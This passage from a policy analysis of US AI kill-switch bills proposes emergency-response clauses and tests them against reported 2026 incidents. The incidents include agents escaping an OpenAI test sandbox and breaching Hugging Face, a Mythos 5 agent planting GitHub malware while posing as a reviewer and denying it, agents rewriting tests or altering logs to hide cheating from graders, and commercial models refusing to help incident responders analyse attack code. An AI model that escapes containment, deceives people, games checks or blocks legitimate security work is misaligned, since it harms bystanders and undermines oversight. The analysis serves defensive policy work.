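Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the model. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress, although the bill sets no deadline.

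The bill would let the secretary give orders, but it isn't a standing authorization, because the secretary would have to make a new decision each time. If an agent escaped at 3 a.m., CISA would have to wait while the secretary consulted two other senior officials.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week before the request was decided, and a company that only just met the revenue test would lose about $9.6 million in sales in that time. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it filed within 60 days.

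Only the company could use this appeal process. A hospital that relied on the model might get a notice, but the bill gives it no way to challenge the order. A clinic whose scheduling software stopped working because it ran on the model would have no appeal either. The order has no end date.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after a hearing. A company that earned more than $20 million a day from a model, or $7.3 billion a year, could lose more by obeying a full shutdown order than by paying the fine. The attorney general could ask a court to force the company to comply, but that would take time.

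Another clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters probably meant minor faults, but the literal wording could also excuse a kill switch that failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in time.

### Problems with the trigger

The secretary could act only after an incident "has occurred," but three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. An agent that disabled its monitoring software would meet the trigger before it hurt anyone.

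The bill leaves a gap for systems that have behaved badly only in tests. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in half of a developer's trials, without reaching any outside computer, and the developer still plans to release it the next day. The secretary could not order a delay, because test results alone are not a covered incident. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when describing the measures that companies might have to be able to take.

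The exclusion for testing could also defeat the bill's purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released, and asks whether the bill would cover it. The government could answer that "red-teaming" requires a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment by the time it enters another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the whole attack took place during a test.

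The bill is also unclear about whether it covers new models. The revenue test refers to income from "such technology," which could mean that each model must have earned $500 million in the previous year, and no unreleased model could meet that requirement. On a looser reading, a company that qualifies through an older product is covered for all its large models. The drafters could settle this by counting a company's total AI revenue.

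The word "goal" is a bigger problem. A coding agent that cannot repair a program may rewrite the program's tests so that the broken version passes. Nobody intended that goal, so the agent has arguably created a loss-of-control scenario. If so, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days, and the secretary could issue a proportionate order. The bill's four examples are more serious, but they follow the word "including," so they do not limit the definition.

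The same word might also exclude a serious attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, described the Hugging Face incident as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it," in an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). On that description, a developer could argue that it intended the goal and objected only to the method. But the system still entered the victim's computers without permission, which matters more to the victim than what the developer intended.

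"Developer or operator" is ambiguous too. When a criminal uses a commercial model to steal passwords, the operator intends the theft but the developer does not. The definition might cover only goals that neither of them intended, which would exclude this case. If it also covers goals that only one of them intended, ordinary misuse would count as loss of control.

Even with a perfect definition, the company could not reach some copies of the model. The order binds "the covered entity at issue," so the secretary must first know whose model is attacking. The mid-sized firm in the previous section, which retrained a licensed model for hacking work, would probably earn too little to be covered.

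### The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent risk

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose an earlier trigger in a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and expressly covers models that a company uses only internally.

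A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The comparison with a person's crime is useful because it lets an official act when there is nobody to prosecute.

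The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending," which weakens the word because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. The secretary could therefore argue that almost any catastrophic risk is imminent. But the required harm is very large. An agent about to shut down a small hospital might threaten 20 lives and fall below the threshold, although it would meet the Kill Switch Act's test of 10 deaths once it had killed 10 people.

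| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger for an order | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Covered |
| When the order ends | No date | After 45 days at most if provisional, or 90 days if final, with renewals |
| Review by the department | Within five days of a petition | Within 30 days of a request for a hearing |
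| Review by a court | On a petition filed within 60 days | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Largest daily fine for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million, with prison possible for willful violations |

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, and in an emergency the secretary could issue it without hearing from the company. The secretary could not reissue the same order without materially different facts. A final order would need written findings. This is a good way to combine speed with care, but a company could wait weeks before a court could consider whether the provisional order was justified.

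An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted with them. The order would cover more than the Kill Switch Act does, but it would not stop a copy that no person controls.

The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order based on such a risk was unenforceable.

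### Three meanings of loss of control

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report "loss of control" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, but it does not define the term. One company might report every agent that ignored an instruction, while another might report only agents that escaped.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and separately defines "scheming behavior," in which a system deceives its designers or operators. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote the bill to create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would estimate how likely each system was to cause a serious incident and recommend ways to contain it. Broad definitions do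 less harm in a testing program than in a trigger for emergency action, because a tester can record odd behavior without shutting anything down.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment written for governments, uses the term only for extreme cases, where control is almost impossible to regain. An emergency order issued at that point would come too late.

The same phrase can therefore describe both a coding agent that cheats on a test and an irreversible disaster. An emergency law would be clearer if it left the phrase out and listed the actions by an AI system that allow officials to intervene.

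### Conduct, capability or status

A capability trigger is based on what a system could do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a test can identify which models need strong safeguards before release. It works poorly for identifying an emergency, because a capable model may be doing ordinary work for millions of people.

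A status trigger, such as a list of known rogue copies, helps once investigators have identified an agent. It doesn't help with a new one. Conduct is the better basis for the first response, and a drafter could define it like this:

> An AI system acts without authority if it enters or alters a computer, takes credentials or copies itself, and neither its operator nor the owner of the affected computer has permitted the act. Permission to test a system covers only computers whose owners have agreed to the test.

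Like the military test for hostile intent, this clause relies on observable facts, so no one has to prove the system's intent. It covers an agent that escapes from an evaluation, and it does not require anyone to be hurt. It leaves criminals who deliberately use AI agents to ordinary criminal law. But it also covers trivial intrusions, such as an agent opening a web page that should have required a password, so on its own it should allow only mild, temporary measures.

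For stronger measures, the drafter could add a test of threatened harm:

> An official may suspend a model for all its users if the system's conduct makes death, serious injury or major damage likely within 72 hours.

The official would not have to wait for ten deaths, and the time limit gives "imminent" a definite meaning. But an agent that spread quietly for a month might never meet the test, and any prediction can be wrong. Officials could still use the milder measures against such an agent while they looked for its other copies.

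### How much proof, and from whom

Neither House bill states how sure the secretary must be before issuing a first order. In a later hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Kill Switch Act requires the response to be proportionate but uses the same trigger for suspending one account as for shutting down a model.

The earlier arithmetic on mistaken action shows why that is a problem. Suppose a rogue agent would cause $100 million in damage if nobody stopped it. Suspending one innocent customer's account might cost $10,000, so suspension would save money on average once the chance that the agent was rogue passed about 0.01 percent. Shutting the model down for everyone by mistake might cost $50 million, which raises the threshold to about 33 percent. Officials shouldn't suspend accounts on a one-in-ten-thousand chance,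 since thousands of innocent accounts might look that suspicious, but they clearly need less proof to suspend an account than to shut down the model.

| Step | Proof required | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or disconnect one server | Reasonable suspicion based on specific facts | 24 hours |
| Suspend a model for all users | More likely than not that both tests are met | Seven days |
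| Delete a copy | Clear and convincing evidence, with a preserved copy where possible | None, because deletion may be permanent |

These standards would let officials start acting on weak evidence without letting them destroy property on a guess, though they would be harder to learn than a single rule. The law would need to stop officials from renewing a 24-hour suspension every day on the same evidence, perhaps by copying the FRONTIER Act's limit on repeated provisional orders.

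The developer often has the best evidence, but it may want to protect its product or blame someone else. The Kill Switch Act would give it 15 days to report an incident. An agent that needed 17 minutes to steal passwords could do so many times before then. The FRONTIER Act would shorten the deadline to 72 hours, which is still far too slow for a response, though it would require a report to the police within 24 hours if life is in danger.

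A drafter could give the first finding to a duty officer:

> A trained CISA duty officer may certify the facts for a 24-hour suspension. At least one source of evidence must be independent of the developer. A longer suspension requires approval from CISA's director.

The officer could compare the developer's logs with records from the victim or the hosting company. This would make it harder to hide the agent with false logs, but it could delay action if only the developer knew about the escape. An exception could let the officer act on the developer's evidence alone when the developer is reporting its own system.

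### When nobody knows who is attacking

In the first minutes of an attack, the victim may see only stolen passwords and a stream of commands. The attack could come from a rogue agent, a criminal using an agent or a person with an ordinary hacking program. Both House bills direct their orders at a known developer, and neither has a clause for an unidentified attacker.

> For the first 24 hours, an official may order that an account or server carrying out an unauthorized intrusion be disconnected, without establishing whether an AI system or a person is responsible. The order may go to the operator or to any company that supplies the computing power or network connection.

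This would save the time that investigators now spend working out who is responsible. It would also allow action against copies the developer can't reach, as long as the hosting company is subject to American law. This clause drops the conduct clause's requirement that officials know the operator did not permit the intrusion, because they could not know that before identifying the operator.

The drawback is that Congress would be giving officials a much broader power. They could disconnect human hackers as well as rogue AI systems, along with innocent customers whose accounts the hackers had stolen. Officials would also have to prepare for criminals who imitate the habits of a competitor's agent in the hope that the government will suspend the competitor's model. The clause should therefore permit action only against the account or server involved in the attack, and never against a whole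 model.

An owner who loses service should be able to call a reviewer at any hour and get a decision within the 24 hours. If nobody answers, the order should end on time. That would reverse the rule in the Kill Switch Act, under which the government wins if the secretary doesn't respond.

### Arguments over a kill switch

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so people must be able to stop them. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. In a statement from Lieu's office, Moran described keeping humans able to control what they build as stewardship. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

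The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave the company no formal way to appeal, which strengthens the case for a statute with a defined trigger. Such a statute would be fairer, even if its procedures were imperfect.

Thierer thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He is probably right about the current bill, because it involves consultations and relies on the developer. He also fears that companies will settle for the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. That concern applies to most safety rules and is a reason to update them. His concern that American rules will put developers at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors seems weaker here, because the bill applies only to companies with large revenues and mainly requires them to be able to switch off their own product.

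His most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power. Reason notes that concerns about free speech also helped end a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch." If an unintended "goal" is enough to trigger an order, a secretary who disliked a model's political answers could describe them as unintended. A trigger based on unauthorized access to computers would leave much less room for such abuse.

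A shutdown could also hurt businesses that depend on the model, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and the danger to critical infrastructure, but it does not require a working backup before an order takes effect.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would let developers decide when to shut down a model. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but would not let the government operate it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyzes prescriptions. Lieu's cost and revenue tests partly address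 that concern, although a prescription program built on a large model would still stop working if that model were shut down. Kennedy's approach lowers the risk of government abuse but would not help if a developer refused to act.

### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027. Congress could attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip export bills to the defense bill, but did not mention Lieu's bill.

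If H.R. 9917 fails this year, Lieu will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, and their party will control both houses from January. President Trump could still veto any bill.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November. Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their main known disagreement is over state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, while Trahan's outline would let states keep stricter rules.

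Moran has helped found a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Its findings could give the drafters of the next bill better evidence about what the trigger needs to cover, though the caucus cannot order a shutdown itself.

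## A complete draft tested on the incidents of 2026

The draft below fills in the seven parts of a standing authorization with the clauses and safeguards from earlier sections. It is an illustration, kept short so it can be tested against real incidents. A bill would need many more pages of definitions.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An account, server or AI system enters or alters a computer, takes credentials or copies itself without the computer owner's permission. Permission to test a system covers only computers whose owners have agreed to the test. |
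| Decision-maker | The official named for each step in the next table. |
| Permitted actions | Only the listed steps, plus preserving logs. The official orders the developer, operator or hosting company to act. If none of them can act in time, the FBI may do so itself. |
| Reachable targets | Accounts, servers and models in the United States that take part in the intrusion. A server abroad only with the host country's consent or the president's written finding of necessity. |
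| Laws lifted | For these actions only: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the wiretap laws and the Stored Communications Act. Nobody may sue a company for obeying an order. |
| Review | The official telephones the owner at once and notifies a judge within six hours and Congress within 48. An owner who appeals gets a decision within 24 hours. A public fund pays innocent owners. |
| Expiry | Each order ends on time unless the official renews it on new evidence. The whole authorization ends after five years. |

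### Which official takes which step

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to shutting down a single data center. Class 1 covers interrupting important infrastructure, such as a cloud company's computers across a whole region. Class 2 covers shutting down power or industry on a large scale, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent something worse. Each higher class needs approval from more senior people.

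| Step | Class | Who decides | Proof required | Order ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or disconnect one server | 0 | CISA duty officer | Reasonable suspicion based on specific facts | 24 hours |
| Suspend a model for all users | 0 | CISA's director | More likely than not that the trigger is met and serious harm will follow within 72 hours | Seven days |
| Delete a copy | 0 | A judge | Clear and convincing evidence | No limit, because deletion may be permanent |
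| Shut down a cloud region or major network link | 1 | Homeland security secretary | Clear and convincing evidence of a threat to many lives | 12 hours |
| Shut down power or networks nationwide | 2 | Nobody in advance | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The Class 1 limit is short because hospitals and water plants may depend on the same cloud region, and the harm to them grows every hour.

The draft leaves out Class 2. Gruetzemacher says a Class 2 shutdown needs extremely high confidence and the highest political approval, and that false alarms make automatic triggers generally unsuitable for it. He makes an exception for a disaster that has already destroyed people's ability to respond. A president facing that would have to decide at the time, because nobody can sensibly sign the order years ahead.

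His paper builds on several 2025 reports from the research organization RAND. As he describes them, one by Somani and colleagues covers how to prepare and coordinate organizations, and one by Boudreaux and colleagues covers the institutions a government needs beforehand. A third, by Vermeer, examines technical ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide, including shutting down the internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and releasing other AI programs. One program would hunt the rogue system, and another, "digital vermin," would spread through computers and compete with it for resources.

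The draft does not permit digital vermin, hunter programs or a global network shutdown. Digital vermin would have to enter a huge number of bystanders' computers, and Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter program would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. He also reports that Vermeer thinks a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult.

Gruetzemacher would probably object to the draft's short time limits. He argues that officials should keep each measure against a hostile AI in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, since a dormant copy could wait for the order to end. The draft lets an official renew an order on new evidence, such as the discovery of another copy. Without new evidence, the order must lapse, and a well-hidden copy might survive.

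When systems get out of control by accident, without any AI working against people, he instead recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, so the draft starts with a mild, reversible step for both.

None of the 2026 incidents went beyond Class 0. They also weren't loss of control as Gruetzemacher defines it, because people regained control without extreme cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, would probably call them "deviations," their term for events too small to count as national emergencies. The researchers warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials may be "crying wolf" over minor events, which is another reason for the draft to avoid the term.

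### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. But the agents could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used flaws in it to get out of the sandbox. They were looking for the test's answers, which they guessed were stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

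Most of the times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. They are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and takes it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. |
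| July 9 | Agents take over an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud service. |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents its internal configuration. |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action in the attack, after Hugging Face cuts network access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises another alert. |
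| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |

The agents met the draft's trigger long before July 11. On May 26, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on the site. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these.

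The draft would not have helped at that stage, because nobody outside OpenAI had to be told. It therefore needs another clause:

> A developer or operator, including a government agency, must telephone the duty officer within an hour of learning that its AI system has met the trigger or broken out of a test environment.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to call by July 5, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The call might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took Artifactory offline that day without being ordered to, and the agents later escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. A 24-hour suspension would also have ended before OpenAI resumed the tests. Even so, the draft would have given the officer a chance to question the restart, whereas H.R. 9917 might not have applied because it excludes structured testing.

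Hugging Face's security tools also raised alerts during the attack, but the company did not treat them urgently enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If the company had called the duty officer on July 11, it could not have said who was attacking. Five days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) still said it did not know which model was responsible. Under the draft, the officer could still have ordered Modal to disconnect the application the agents were using.

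That order would have affected few bystanders. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says the agents stayed inside one customer's container, a walled-off space for running a program, and affected no other customer. But the order might only have slowed the attack. noze reports that the agents passed commands through more than 100 single-use addresses on a public service. They could have looked for another base.

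Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs from the Modal application during what it called a "counter-intervention." Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, in which it does not say who gave permission. If Modal's customer agreed, the CFAA probably did not prohibit this. Without permission, Hugging Face would have faced the same legal risk as the hospital-billing company in the earlier example. Under the draft, the officer could have ordered Modal to preserve the logs, so Hugging Face would not have had to fetch them itself.

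The attack was over by July 14, but the agents behind it were still running at OpenAI, and the company didn't link them to the attack for another week. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face said the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had come up in its investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed that name. An officer with both companies' records might have linked the agents to the attack sooner.

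The delay on July 19 happened because OpenAI was slow to recognize what the alert meant and decide to act, not because it lacked legal authority. It owned the machines and could have stopped the tests whenever it liked, but it didn't begin to do so until more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

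Shutting down the models took even longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25, then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. If CISA's director had suspended the models on July 20, the seven-day order would have expired on July 27, two days before the second shutdown. Finding the other version would have justified a new order, but that version could have run between the two orders. The director should be able to renew a suspension once if the developer has not finished searching for copies.

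This account of OpenAI's response comes mostly from OpenAI itself. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior without payment from OpenAI, but they did not examine how the company investigated the incident.

Responders also need AI models that won't block their work. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked many of the requests because they contained real attack code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. The duty officer's team should have a suitable model ready before an incident.

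### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem at the end of July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off some of their safeguards. AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

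In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two software developers unconnected to the exercise for targets. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent set up fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and submitted a change containing hidden malware to a real project. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed the developers to press them to accept the change. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it and swapped in a new version of the malware, but the developer refused the change.

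The exercise began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's monitoring flagged a connection through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that some of the agents' actions had limited real-world effects, but that the most serious attempts failed.

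This case probably did not meet the draft's trigger. GitHub lets people propose changes to public projects, so the agent did not enter anyone's computer by submitting one. The malware would have entered a computer only if somebody had accepted and run it. The trigger should therefore also cover an AI system that "tries to" do any of the listed things. This wording would also cover harmless failures, such as an agent trying an old password, which is another reason to allow only mild measures at first.

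GPT-5.6 Sol's attack might not meet even the broader trigger. The model put a malicious server on the public internet, but aimed it at a machine inside the exercise, which AISI had allowed it to attack. It also got past four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with outside companies, which could close the accounts under their own rules.

Scientific American notes that the agents never broke out of AISI's sandboxes, because the institute had given them internet access. A reporting duty limited to breakouts would have missed this incident, so the draft's duty also covers systems that meet the trigger. But the draft is an American law and could not require a British agency to report. At most, an American officer could have asked GitHub to suspend the accounts or, if the trigger was met, ordered it to do so.

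AISI needed no new legal power to stop the exercise, because it controlled the machines. The delay came from detection, which took up to three days, depending on when the first unauthorized action happened. The GitHub user who spotted the malicious change had part of the evidence but probably could not have known that an AI agent in a government test had made it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

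An OpenAI agent entered a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. If the agent did not have the portal owner's permission, its entry met the trigger on the first day.

The portal's operator and OpenAI were best placed to notice, because each had access to records the other lacked. OpenAI's August report does not establish when the company knew. Its table of key events covers the Hugging Face attack and has no entries between June 17 and June 26. The report says that OpenAI reviewed many past training and test runs after that attack, and such a review can uncover an intrusion months later.

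Australia could lawfully have closed the portal or changed its passwords as soon as it knew, and OpenAI could have stopped the agent. By September, an order to disconnect the agent might have achieved nothing, because it had probably finished its work.

Whether the law was also to blame depends on when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. If it knew in August, a duty to warn the victim would have saved weeks, but if it found out on September 9, the problem was almost entirely detection. The draft requires a call only to an American duty officer. It should also require the developer to tell the owner of the affected computer within the same hour, even if the owner is abroad, so the owner can look for stolen data without waiting for two governments to talk.

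### A thousand false alarms a day

All three incidents suggest that the government should invest in detection. But even a very accurate detector would flag many harmless AI agents if it monitored every agent in the country.

Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day and one of them is rogue. A detector that catches 99 percent of rogue sessions and flags one innocent session in 10,000 will probably catch the rogue one, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent ones.

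Suppose a second test checks every flagged session. It also catches 99 percent of rogue sessions and wrongly confirms one innocent session in 1,000. If the two tests' errors are independent, about one false alarm a day remains.

| Evidence | Rogue sessions flagged per day | Innocent sessions flagged per day | Chance that a flagged session is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 0.99 | About 1,000 | About 0.1 percent |
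| Both tests | 0.98 | About 1 | About 50 percent |

A flag from the first test should lead only to closer monitoring and the second test. A duty officer should not be able to suspend accounts on that flag alone, because this would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers every day. Their appeals would also overwhelm the reviewers, since 1,000 appeals at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours a day.

After both tests, the chance is about even. That is enough for a 24-hour suspension but well below the earlier 80 percent threshold for erasing a server with valuable records. It is also just short of "more likely than not," the draft's standard for suspending a whole model, and that suspension also requires a finding of serious harm.

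The second test has to be independent of the first. If it relied on the same logs and confirmed one in 10 of the first test's false alarms, about 100 innocent sessions a day would remain. A session flagged by both tests would then have only about a 1 percent chance of being rogue. An agent might also tamper with the logs. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to alter their message records to hide cheating from automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors relied on. Records from the victim or hosting company would help with both problems.

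The right standard also depends on how common rogue behavior is where the agent is running. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model got into a real organization's systems. If one run in 47,000 is rogue, a flag from the first test has about a 17 percent chance of being right. In AISI's exercise, where 10 of 122 runs went wrong, the chance would be more than 99 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because agents in a hacking exercise are allowed to do many things that look suspicious and would set off more false alarms.

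A developer running a hacking test should therefore act on much less evidence than an official watching ordinary customers. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Staff thus treat a serious alert as real until they disprove it, much as the crew of the USS Vincennes treated an aircraft labelled "assumed hostile" as a threat until someone cleared it. But a mistake under OpenAI's rule only pauses an experiment on the company's own machines.

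The draft could set the two standards like this:

A duty officer may suspend a customer's account for 24 hours only if two independent sources of evidence point to that account. An operator testing an AI system with safeguards switched off must pause the test after a single serious alert, unless the operator can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
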